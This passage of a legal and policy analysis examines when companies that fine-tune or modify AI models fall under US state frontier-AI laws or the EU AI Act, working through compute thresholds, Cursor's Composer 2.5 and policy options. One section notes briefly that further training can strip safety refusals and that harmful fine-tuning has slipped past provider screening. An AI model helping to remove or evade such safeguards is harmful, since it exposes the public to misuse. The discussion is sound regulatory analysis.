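C's own total can also grow from one version to the next. Suppose C spends 5 × 10^25 operations on its first version, continues from those weights with 4 × 10^25 for the second, and continues from the second with 2 × 10^25 for the third. The third version includes 1.1 × 10^26 operations of C's own work, so C is a frontier developer on either reading. If C had restarted each time from the upstream developer's weights, its third version would include only 2 × 10^25 of its own. C therefore needs to record which weights each run started from, as well as how much computing the run used.

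### Training on someone else's service

Company B fine-tuned a closed model through the upstream developer's service. If its 20,000 clauses average 500 tokens and training goes through them three times, the model processes 30 million tokens. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token, the training takes about 1.8 × 10^19 operations.

B initiated this training and the upstream developer ran it on its own chips. It is less clear who used the computing power, but on the own-compute reading the answer doesn't change either company's status. If B used it, B's total is still less than one five-millionth of the threshold. If the upstream developer used it, that company was already a frontier developer.

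Under the inherited-compute reading, B could be a frontier developer because it initiated some training of a frontier model. B would reply that the upstream developer "applies" the modification, since B never held the weights and cannot change or secure them. That reply seems sound for a small job on a closed service, but it would be weaker if B rented only the chips and ran the training itself.

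In the same setup, the upstream developer might owe a new transparency report each time it made a customer's private version available, if that version counted as a "substantially modified" frontier model. With thousands of fine-tuning customers, this would be absurd for jobs like B's. A customer that used 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning through the service would be a harder case.

Several companies often share the work of reinforcement learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team at the coding software company Cursor, describes how Cursor's training system updated the weights of its Composer 2 model while the hosting company Fireworks AI ran the model to generate the attempts at each task. The clause counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which is broad enough to include generating those attempts. A company that counted only the weight updates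 would probably understate its total.

Most of the computing used to generate work in this example should also count toward Cursor's total, because Cursor chose the tasks, set the rewards and used the results. Fireworks was closer to a cloud company that only rents out chips.

### Cursor's Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, is a real case in which the modifier did most of the training. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the computing went into Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a secondary source, Cursor's chart split the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2.5 and its predecessor, Kimi K2.

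Cursor's figure is a share without a total, but Moonshot's technical reports give enough data for a rough estimate of the total. The formula is the same as for a small fine-tune, six operations per weight per token. The Kimi models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the weights for each token, so the calculation counts only active weights. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32.6 billion active weights (out of 1.04 trillion) and 15.5 trillion pre-training tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports about 15 trillion tokens of further training on that model.

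| Step | Arithmetic | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 pre-training | 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Further training for Kimi K2.5 | 6 × 32.6 billion × 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot's total | Sum of the two | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2.5's total, if Moonshot's part is 15% | 6.0 × 10^24 ÷ 0.15 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's own part | 85% of 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

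The two Moonshot stages come out almost equal, which matches the equal split in the chart. Cursor may well have made a similar calculation.

The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the formula leaves out Moonshot's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training, and some overhead within the model. It also overcounts slightly, because part of the 15 trillion tokens trained only a much smaller image component. If Moonshot used 75% more computing than the estimate, its part would be 1.05 × 10^25 and Composer 2.5's total would be 7 × 10^25. A reasonable range is therefore 4 to 7 × 10^25, all below the threshold.

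Moonshot's computing would have to be about two and a half times the estimated amount for the total to reach 10^26, and Cursor's own computing would have to be about three times the estimated amount to reach 10^26 by itself. If the range is right, Composer 2.5 did not make Cursor a frontier developer, whether or not Moonshot's computing counts.

The 85% is the least certain input, because Cursor does not state what it is a share of. If it is a share of chip-hours, the answer could change, because newer chips do more operations per hour. Cursor trained Composer 2 on recent Nvidia chips with low-precision number formats, which speed up training by using fewer bits per number. If its chips did three times as many operations per hour as Moonshot's, Cursor's own part would be about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold. The 85% is more likely a share of operations, because Cursor could estimate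 Moonshot's operations from public reports but would need Moonshot's records to know its chip-hours.

The state laws also count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A multiplication on four-bit numbers counts as much toward the 10^26-operation threshold as one on sixteen-bit numbers, although it costs less to run. As low-precision training spreads, a company modifying a model will be able to get closer to the threshold on the same budget.

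The computing used to train Composer 2 probably doesn't count toward Composer 2.5's total, because Cursor started Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 weights rather than from Composer 2. Cursor also trains Composer continuously on real user interactions and releases an improved version several times a day. A company that did this close to the threshold would have to keep a running total of its computing after release, and a routine update could make it a frontier developer.

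Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times as much total computing. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that means 4 to 7 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. There would be no earlier model whose computing had to be counted, but it would have to be decided which of the two companies had trained the new one.

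### Whether a coding model is a foundation model

Cursor could also argue that Composer 2.5 is too narrow to pass the three-part test for a foundation model, however much computing power went into training it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls Composer 2 "a specialized model designed for agentic software engineering" and contrasts it with general-purpose alternatives. Cursor's extra pre-training used mostly code. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 followed the same training recipe. The article lists Cursor's additional data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't check how broad that data was.

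The argument is weakest on training data. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge, and K2.5 added images. Cursor's later training did not change what the model was first trained on. The argument is also weak on adaptability, since Composer 2 answers questions, writes plans and monitors long-running jobs as well as editing code.

Cursor's best argument that its model is not a foundation model rests on the phrase "designed for generality of output," because Cursor plainly designed the model for software engineering. But if that were enough, any developer could exempt a general model from the law by ending its training with many coding tasks. The cumulative-compute clause also suggests that a foundation model can remain one after a developer modifies it. A regulator would probably treat a model like Composer 2.5 as a foundation model if it were large enough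 to matter.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cursor became a wholly owned subsidiary, as Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) had reported it would. Full ownership is control under any definition, so the companies are affiliates and their revenues are added together for the $500 million test.

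SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from rockets and satellites, so since August Cursor would have been in the upper tier if it were a frontier developer. Its own sales would soon have put it there anyway. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* gives its annualised revenue as $2 billion in February 2026 and $3 billion by the end of April. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, while the laws use revenue for a full calendar year, so these figures do not show which tier Cursor would have been in when it released Composer 2.5 in May. But at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, Cursor would have passed $500 million for 2026 within about three months.

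The SpaceX group includes xAI, whose Grok-3 was over the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, but xAI's training compute does not count toward Cursor's Composer 2.5 just because the same group owns both companies. Composer 2.5's training compute is still perhaps 4 to 7 × 10^25 operations.

Joint training is different. Bloomberg reports that in July 2026, before the purchase closed, SpaceX and Cursor launched their first joint model, Grok 4.5, for coding, finance and legal work. That range would make it hard to call the model specialised. If training it took more than 10^26 operations, SpaceXAI is almost certainly a frontier developer for it. Cursor could argue that it supplied data and staff while SpaceXAI used the computing power. New York and Illinois could answer that the two companies acted in concert.

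The choice between the two readings would still matter within the group if Cursor, as a separate subsidiary, took a Grok model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and trained it further with 2 × 10^25. On the own-compute reading, xAI would be a frontier developer and Cursor would not, unless a state treated them as one person. If Cursor then released the modified model under its own name, it would be unclear whether xAI owed a new transparency report for it.

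## When a downstream company becomes a model provider in the EU

The European Commission judges whether a company has modified a model enough to take on duties for it by comparing the compute used for the modification with the original model's compute, not with a fixed total. Company C and Cursor can both argue that they fall outside the state laws, but both would probably be providers of a general-purpose model in the EU if they sell there.

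### Model provider, system provider and deployer

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model combined with the parts that make it usable, such as an interface. Company A's chatbot involves the three main roles. The upstream developer that trained the model and offers it through an API is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Company A is the provider of an AI system, because it built the chatbot and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

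A system provider's duties depend on what the system does, so A has them even though it never changed the model's weights. From 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), A must design the chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine. If A sold a tool that ranked job applicants, the tool would normally be high-risk, and A would have much heavier duties from 2 December 2027.

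The rules on general-purpose models apply only to the provider. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, contrasts them with the rules on AI systems, which also cover deployers, importers and distributors. In its example, an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market isn't the model's provider and doesn't have to check that the model complies.

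A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there commercially for the first time, whether paid or free, through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. A developer in California or Beijing can therefore be a provider, in which case it normally has to appoint a representative in the EU.

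Internal use can also count. If an insurer trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide claims from people in France, it would have placed the model on the market, even without giving customers access, because the use affects those people's rights.

### The one-third test

The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

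For an original model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the threshold for further training is 3 × 10^24, so a company that used 4 × 10^24 operations would be a provider.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same further training takes more compute on a larger model. If the modifier trains the same weights as the original developer, the number of weights cancels out of the usual compute estimate, so the test compares the amounts of training data. A company modifying a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A fine-tune on 30 million tokens is more than 100,000 times smaller than that.

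Reinforcement learning makes the compute harder to count. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data that the company later discarded. For other models, it counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the weights. The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name, so it is uncertain how much of the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks counts when the original model has no systemic risk.

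Compute is only an indicator, so a small modification could in principle make a company a provider. For example, a company might use 10^21 operations to remove the safety training from a powerful open-weight model. That could greatly change the model's systemic risk, and the guidelines' wording would allow the Commission to treat the company as a provider. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also reads compute as only one possible trigger. But the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they pass one third. A company below the threshold could rely on that sentence, though the broader reading fits the guidelines better.

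The guidelines also leave open whether a company's successive modifications add up, as Orrick notes. Suppose a company trains a model further three times, each time starting from its own last version and using 15% of the original model's training compute. Each round is below the threshold, but together they come to 45%. Orrick advises companies to track their modifications continuously, which is sensible because the Commission treats all later training by a model's own provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

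A similar problem arises when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, a second adds 1.5 × 10^24 and becomes a provider, and a third adds 1.2 × 10^24. The third company's compute is 40% of the first company's, but only 27% of the total behind the version it modified. The second comparison seems better because the third company started from the second company's model, but the guidelines don't specify which one to use.

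A company that distils a larger model into a smaller one has trained a new model, so it would more naturally be an ordinary provider than a modifier, and the one-third test wouldn't protect it. When adding up its training compute, it can leave out the compute used to train the larger model but must count the compute used to generate private training data. Training a model with only about a billion weights can take enough compute to reach the 10^23 figure for a general-purpose model.

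### When the original figure is unknown

If a modifier can't reasonably be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead.

| Original model | Reference figure | Threshold for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | 10^25 operations | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model | 10^23 operations | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

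The guidelines use these figures only when a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, though *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists them as if they always applied. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A modifier that knows this can use up to a third of that, 6.7 × 10^25 operations, before it passes its threshold, while one that can't find out or estimate the figure reaches its threshold at 3.3 × 10^24, which is twenty times lower.

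A company planning heavy training on a closed model therefore has a reason to ask the upstream developer for the model's training compute, even in confidence. If the developer refuses, the company should keep a record of the refusal and its own estimate. Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, provided they document their assumptions. Near the threshold, an error within that margin can change the result. A company that used 3 × 10^24 operations on a model it believes took 10^25 has used 30% of the original compute, but if the original took only 8 × 10^24, the share is 37.5%.

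### What a new provider has to document

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to cover only its changes in its technical documentation, and only the data it added in its copyright policy and public summary of training content. For example, a company that trained a model further on 6 trillion tokens of medical text would describe that text and training, but would not have to reconstruct what the upstream developer did. A modifier based outside the EU may also need a representative there.

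The limit doesn't apply to the systemic risk duties. If the original model was classified as having systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will. It must also evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. A company can't sensibly do this for the modification alone, because dangerous capabilities could come from the original provider's training or its own.

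The provider can contest the classification by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission treats that standard as changing over time, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may not be in 2027. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't help its case, because the Commission's view is that they manage the risk but don't prove there is none.

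### Building on a model whose developer excludes the EU

A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. Suppose a Texas developer supplies a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into a records tool and sells the tool to a hospital in Lyon. The sale places the model on the EU market. The Texas developer is normally the provider, even though it never dealt with anyone in Europe.

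If the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Canadian company becomes the provider of the model as well as of the tool. A licence term that bans use in the EU would probably be clear enough, but simply not advertising there would not.

This company could face heavier duties than one that modifies a model. The Commission limits the documentation duties for modifiers, but this company hasn't modified anything. On a plain reading, it would have to document the whole model and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the systemic-risk duties would apply too.

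The exemption for open-source models probably wouldn't help. It covers only models without systemic risk and requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on EU use. The company would probably also breach its licence. An integrator that sells in Europe should therefore check its upstream terms for territorial limits, including the terms of any open-weight model it downloaded.

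### Companies A to D

The table assumes that all four companies sell in the EU. The figure for Company B's original model is the same assumption as before.

| Company | Its own training | Original model | One third of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chatbot integrator | None | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Provider of an AI system only |
| B, small fine-tune | About 1.8 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | Provider of an AI system only |
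| C, reinforcement learning on open weights | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Provider of a model with presumed systemic risk |
| D, reseller | None | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Not a model provider in the ordinary case |

Company A would become the model's provider only if its upstream developer had excluded the EU. Company B is also far below the threshold. Even if B didn't know the original model's training compute, its own training compute would be more than 180,000 times smaller than the fallback threshold for models with systemic risk. The Commission also considers who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model through an API. The upstream developer controls them in B's case, so B may not count as the modifier.

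Company C used 83% as much compute as the upstream developer, which is well over the threshold. The original model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk, and C would have all the systemic-risk duties. C's $60 million in revenue doesn't exempt it. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, because the limit is the higher of that amount and 3% of revenue, which is only $1.8 million for C.

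Company D resells models that their developers have already placed on the market, which suggests that the developers remain the providers. The Commission's example of a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository supports this, because that developer remains the provider. D should check whether any model in its catalogue excludes the EU. The guidelines address integrators that build such a model into a system, but not resellers that offer it on its own. D didn't develop the model, so it doesn't fit the definition of a provider well, but it would be supplying the model in a market that the developer had excluded.

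### Composer 2.5

Cursor's own training reportedly accounted for 85% of the total compute used for Composer 2.5. That would be about 5.7 times the compute used for Moonshot's base model, or 17 times the one-third threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2.5 to customers in the EU, it is very likely the provider of a general-purpose model there.

Cursor would pass the threshold even if only 6% of its own compute counted, so the result hardly depends on how it measured the split. If the 85% is a share of chip-hours and Cursor's chips were faster than Moonshot's, Cursor's share of the operations would be above 85%.

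Composer 2.5 also probably falls under the presumption of systemic risk, which applies above 10^25 operations. Cursor's own training is estimated at 3.4 × 10^25 operations, and would exceed the threshold even if that estimate were three times too high. The Commission also adds the compute behind any weights a model started from, which here is Moonshot's roughly 6 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5. That amount is probably below the threshold, so Kimi K2.5 may not have systemic risk itself. Cursor would have to notify the Commission, and could then argue that Composer 2.5 doesn't match the most advanced models.

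Cursor could instead argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose, but that argument is no stronger in the EU than under the state laws. The Commission accepts that some large models are too narrow to be general-purpose, such as those that only transcribe speech or play chess, but it counts code as text.

Cursor might have duties before Moonshot does. The Commission treats every version from one large pre-training run by the same provider as the same model, so if Moonshot placed Kimi K2 on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the 2027 deadline for older models could also cover Kimi K2.5. Cursor could not rely on that later deadline. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, interprets the guidelines as applying the rules from 2 August 2025 to a third party that significantly changes an older model, for the part it changed.

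### Modifications below the threshold

Most fine-tuning will stay below the one-third threshold, and it isn't obvious who has to update the model's documentation in those cases. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make, but suggests an exception when the modifier sells the modified model under its own name.

Both parts of that reading are doubtful. The Commission defines a model's lifecycle by the training done by or for its provider, which excludes fine-tuning by an unrelated company. A developer that publishes open weights couldn't document thousands of modifications it never hears about. The exception would also apply to a large share of modifiers, because companies usually sell products under their own names. The one-third test would then have very little effect. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the simpler answer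 that a company well below the threshold is only a system provider. CMS advises such companies to record why they fall below it.

Orrick's concern can still affect a downstream company through its contract with the upstream developer. Orrick recommends that upstream developers require their licensees to report fine-tuning, allow audits, supply documentation, share the cost of updating disclosures, and cover any fine the developer receives because of the licensee's breach. A company like B could therefore have to tell its upstream developer about a fine-tune even though the Act doesn't require it to tell a regulator anything.

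### What upstream providers must give system builders

A model provider must give companies that build AI systems on its model enough information to understand the model and meet their own duties. The provider has to offer this documentation without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. According to the Commission's FAQ, it covers:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and its acceptable use policy;
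- its architecture, number of parameters, and types and formats of input and output;
- what a builder needs to integrate it, including instructions, infrastructure and tools;
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected it.

Company A can use this to answer many of the bank's questions about the model. But the list doesn't include the provider's evaluation results or its training compute. The provider keeps those in a separate file, which it gives on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. This is one reason a company that modifies a closed model may need the fallback thresholds.

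A provider doesn't owe system builders this documentation if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence, doesn't charge for it, and makes the weights and basic information public. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A company building on a small open model may therefore have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Some open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption, because the Commission rules out licences that ban commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users.

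System builders can also complain to the AI Office if a provider breaks the rules, as long as they give reasons. A company that asked a much larger provider for documentation and did not receive it can use a complaint to put pressure on that provider.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission can still classify the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider for not notifying it.

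CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expected these to intensify after August 2026, and reserved formal powers for cases where they fell short. Companies that follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's duties, can expect the Commission to focus on whether they keep to it. Other companies have to explain how they comply and may receive more requests for information.

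### Whether the one-third rule has changed

The one-third rule has not changed since July 2025, although some later commentary cites a text of November 2025. The official publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025, when the Commission approved the content of a draft. The Commission planned to adopt the guidelines formally once they were translated, and the page now has the text in all 24 official languages. The November date would fit that formal adoption.

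A Mayer Brown article dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The April date probably refers to a website update, because in late April 2026 the Commission's web page still presented the July 2025 guidelines and announced no replacement. The article gives the same 10^23 threshold as before and mentions no new rule for modifiers. The Service Desk's answers from the same period give the one-third rule and both fallbacks unchanged.

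The rule changed slightly before July 2025. An earlier comparison, Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), shows that the consultation draft already used the one-third threshold, but under that draft a company's changes to its own model could also create a new model. The final text applies the threshold only to downstream companies.

The Digital Omnibus, the EU law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown mentions no change for modifiers in its account of the law. The Commission could revise the one-third threshold without new legislation, because the threshold appears only in the guidelines. The Commission expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and says its approach may change. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that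 disputes its status as a provider could challenge the threshold itself.

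## Should companies that modify models be covered?

In the EU, a company that does enough further training on someone else's model becomes a provider. The three state laws probably don't cover such a company unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Which approach is better depends on how much risk modifiers add and who is best placed to manage that risk.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out policy options for the EU and the UK and predates California's SB 53. They recommend regulating upstream developers first and keeping duties on modifiers as a fallback. Their term "downstream developer" is broader than "modifier" because it includes anyone who changes a model from the outside, for example by connecting it to tools. Company A, which gave its chatbot a search tool, might count.

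### The argument for coverage

Further training can make a model better at dangerous tasks as well as useful ones. In a 2023 study that Williams and colleagues rely on, Tom Davidson and others estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to match the benchmark improvement from each technique. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

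Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and another company then used a technique that raised the model's score on a benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. On that benchmark, the model would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the state threshold. But if the extra training took 1% of the original compute, the two companies' combined total would be only 4.04 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

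These estimates apply to particular benchmarks and to models several generations old, and some of the techniques, such as better prompting, involve no training. Modifications have also become much larger since 2023. Cursor's own training reportedly made up 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, far more than the fine-tuning in the 2023 study. This shows how much effort a company may now put into modifying a model, but not how much the model's abilities improve, especially in areas that bear on catastrophic risk. Training a model to write better software may also make it better at attacking software.

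Modification can also weaken safeguards. Upstream developers train models to refuse certain requests, and researchers have found that further training can cheaply undo much of this while leaving the model's abilities mostly intact. This can also happen by accident. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe, including models that customers could access only through an API. Company B could therefore weaken its model's refusals by training it on contract clauses, and probably wouldn't notice unless it tested for this.

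An upstream developer that keeps the weights can prevent some harmful modifications by screening customers, inspecting their training data and closing accounts. But it can't foresee every change, and researchers have already got harmful fine-tuning past such checks. A developer that has published the weights has little control beyond its licence terms.

Rules that bind only upstream developers therefore leave a gap. The developer's transparency report describes the model it released, but a modifier may sell a version that behaves differently. A regulator that thinks the modified model is dangerous may have no direct power over the company that modified it. Williams and colleagues also worry that an upstream developer could have a subsidiary do training that the developer is not allowed to do itself. The state laws partly prevent this, because a parent that orders the training has probably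 initiated it.

The argument for coverage is fairly solid up to this point, but it also assumes that duties on modifiers would reduce the risk, which is harder to show. The state laws mostly require companies to publish and report. Someone who removes safeguards to do harm won't file a transparency report, so coverage would work mainly on well-meaning companies that would test more carefully if they had to. Verified cases of harm have also been "surprisingly scarce" so far, according to Williams and colleagues, perhaps because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a modification.

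### The argument against

Many developers modify existing models. Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, and many of them seem to be modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and fine-tuning OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. If one in a hundred of those 18,000 had to report, a regulator would receive reports from 180 companies on a single cloud service, about six times the number of models that Epoch AI expects above the state threshold by the start of 2027.

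The regulator would learn very little from most of those 180 reports, because changes like training a model to answer insurance queries in a friendlier tone don't help anyone build a biological weapon.

Compute is also a poor guide to which modifications matter. A small training run can remove safeguards, while a large one may only make the model better at accounting, and a company can stop just short of any threshold. Williams and colleagues list these drawbacks, but the alternatives they compare also have problems. Headcount and revenue are easy to check but have little to do with risk. Capability gains track risk more closely, but nobody can measure them until training is finished.

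Some companies that modify models couldn't carry out the duties properly. A company that trains a model through an API can't inspect the weights and may know little about the original training data. Few people have experience writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If thousands of companies had to write one, many would probably do it badly. Small firms might leave the market or quietly ignore the law.

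The strength of that objection depends on the duty. It is a strong argument against requiring a retailer with $20 billion in revenue to write a frontier AI framework because it fine-tuned a help-desk model. It is a much weaker argument against asking Company C for incident reports and the basic transparency report. C holds the weights, and a company that can pay for 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning can pay someone to test the result. A high threshold for the modifier's own training would also exclude nearly all of Microsoft's 18,000 customers. Covering heavy modifiers is therefore much easier to defend than covering all modifiers.

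### What Williams and colleagues recommend

Williams and colleagues propose that governments start with voluntary guidance. The guidance would advise modifiers to choose models whose developers provide documentation and accept incident reports, and to update the documentation after changing the model. A modifier that suspected it had raised the risk would assess the model before releasing it, together with the upstream developer if possible. Upstream developers would tell customers which modifications are dangerous and recommend ways to test the modified model.

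When regulators do impose rules on upstream developers, Williams and colleagues want those rules to require risk assessments that consider how others might modify the model. Developers would then add safeguards where feasible, such as vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning jobs, or leaving a safety margin for the changes customers are likely to make. In one example, a developer would have to block fine-tuning above 10% of the original training compute or carry out additional checks. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 2 × 10^25, about a million times what Company B used. Many of these measures would be impractical for open models. They could also lead an upstream developer to ban modification altogether, if that were easier.

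Duties on modifiers would follow only if modified models caused enough harm in spite of these measures. Regulators would then ask up to three questions about each modifier:

1. Does the law already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly alter the safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
3. If it didn't, does it have other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk? Possible signs are a warning from the upstream developer, much greater ability at tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The compute figure might start at 10% of the threshold that applies to upstream developers.

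A covered company that modified a model would have to register with the authority. It would also have to show that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting where the model could run.

With the states' threshold of 10^26, the compute sign in the last question would be 10^25 operations. Company B is far below that, and so is the retailer if its fine-tune took 10^24. Neither would have duties unless it knowingly weakened safeguards or had some other warning. More surprisingly, Company C would have none either. C used 5 × 10^25 operations, but its original model took only 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, so the inquiry would end at the first question. Williams and colleagues intend this, because they want to reinforce the rules on regulated models without extending them to others. But their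 test would not cover a frontier model with no frontier developer, which is the clearest gap in the state laws. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, C's original model would be in scope and C's own compute would be fifty times the 10% figure.

Williams and colleagues also look at how regulators treat modifications in other industries. In aviation, a company that alters a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the new part and its effect on the rest of the plane. Minor changes get lighter treatment. This supports judging a modification by its effect on the whole product. But a company that fine-tunes a model through an API can't inspect it the way an aircraft modifier can inspect a plane.

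### Where legislators have drawn the line

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, expressly covered some companies that modify models. The bill, which the Legislature passed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. A company that did such fine-tuning became a developer with its own duties. Below those thresholds, the original developer kept some responsibility for modified copies, which worried developers of open-weight models.

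SB 1047 would not have covered Company C either, because its original model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill's fine-tuning threshold was fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations, so it would have become a smaller share of the original compute, and therefore stricter, as models grew. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 3% of the original compute, much lower than the EU's one third.

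Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that its test, based on model size and cost, could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to any compute threshold for fine-tuning.

SB 53 followed a year later, with no separate rule for fine-tuned models. Its cumulative-compute clause leaves open whether a company that modifies a model must count the computing operations the upstream developer used to train it. Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it by dropping a requirement for independent audits and reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

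New York's distillation clause was narrower than short summaries suggest. The text Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model only if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. The Act applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so the clause would mainly have affected large laboratories selling smaller versions of their own models. A startup that distilled somebody else's model would rarely have spent that much. Since the March 2026 amendment, a distilled model has counted only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, like any other model.

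Neither state has enacted a rule aimed at ordinary customers who fine-tune models. SB 1047 came closest to covering companies that modify models, but it would have applied only to those spending more than $10 million on a single model.

### California's review of its definitions

The California Department of Technology has to report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its instructions, which it reproduces on a web page about the review, include the aim that "frontier developer" should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A retailer that fine-tunes a model for its help desk isn't at the frontier, however large the original model. The phrase therefore supports counting only a company's own compute, and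 a court could use it when interpreting the current definition.

The department must consider comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition as far as that fits the law's purposes. Three further criteria are that companies can tell early whether the law covers them, that the test is simple, and that outsiders can verify the answer.

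The table applies these criteria to possible tests for modifiers. The last column mostly follows Williams and colleagues' comparison.

| Test | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check? | Does it track risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier's own compute | Yes, from its plans | Fairly; needs only its own records | Rarely, unless it publishes the figure | Poorly; misses cheap changes |
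| Total, including the original training | Only if the upstream figure is known | No, for most closed models | Sometimes, if the original is clearly over the threshold | Reflects the model's power, not the change |
| Measured gain in capability | No | No | Partly, with public benchmarks | Better |
| Knowing alteration of safeguards | Usually | Depends on what counts as significant | Sometimes, by testing the model | Well, for some risks |
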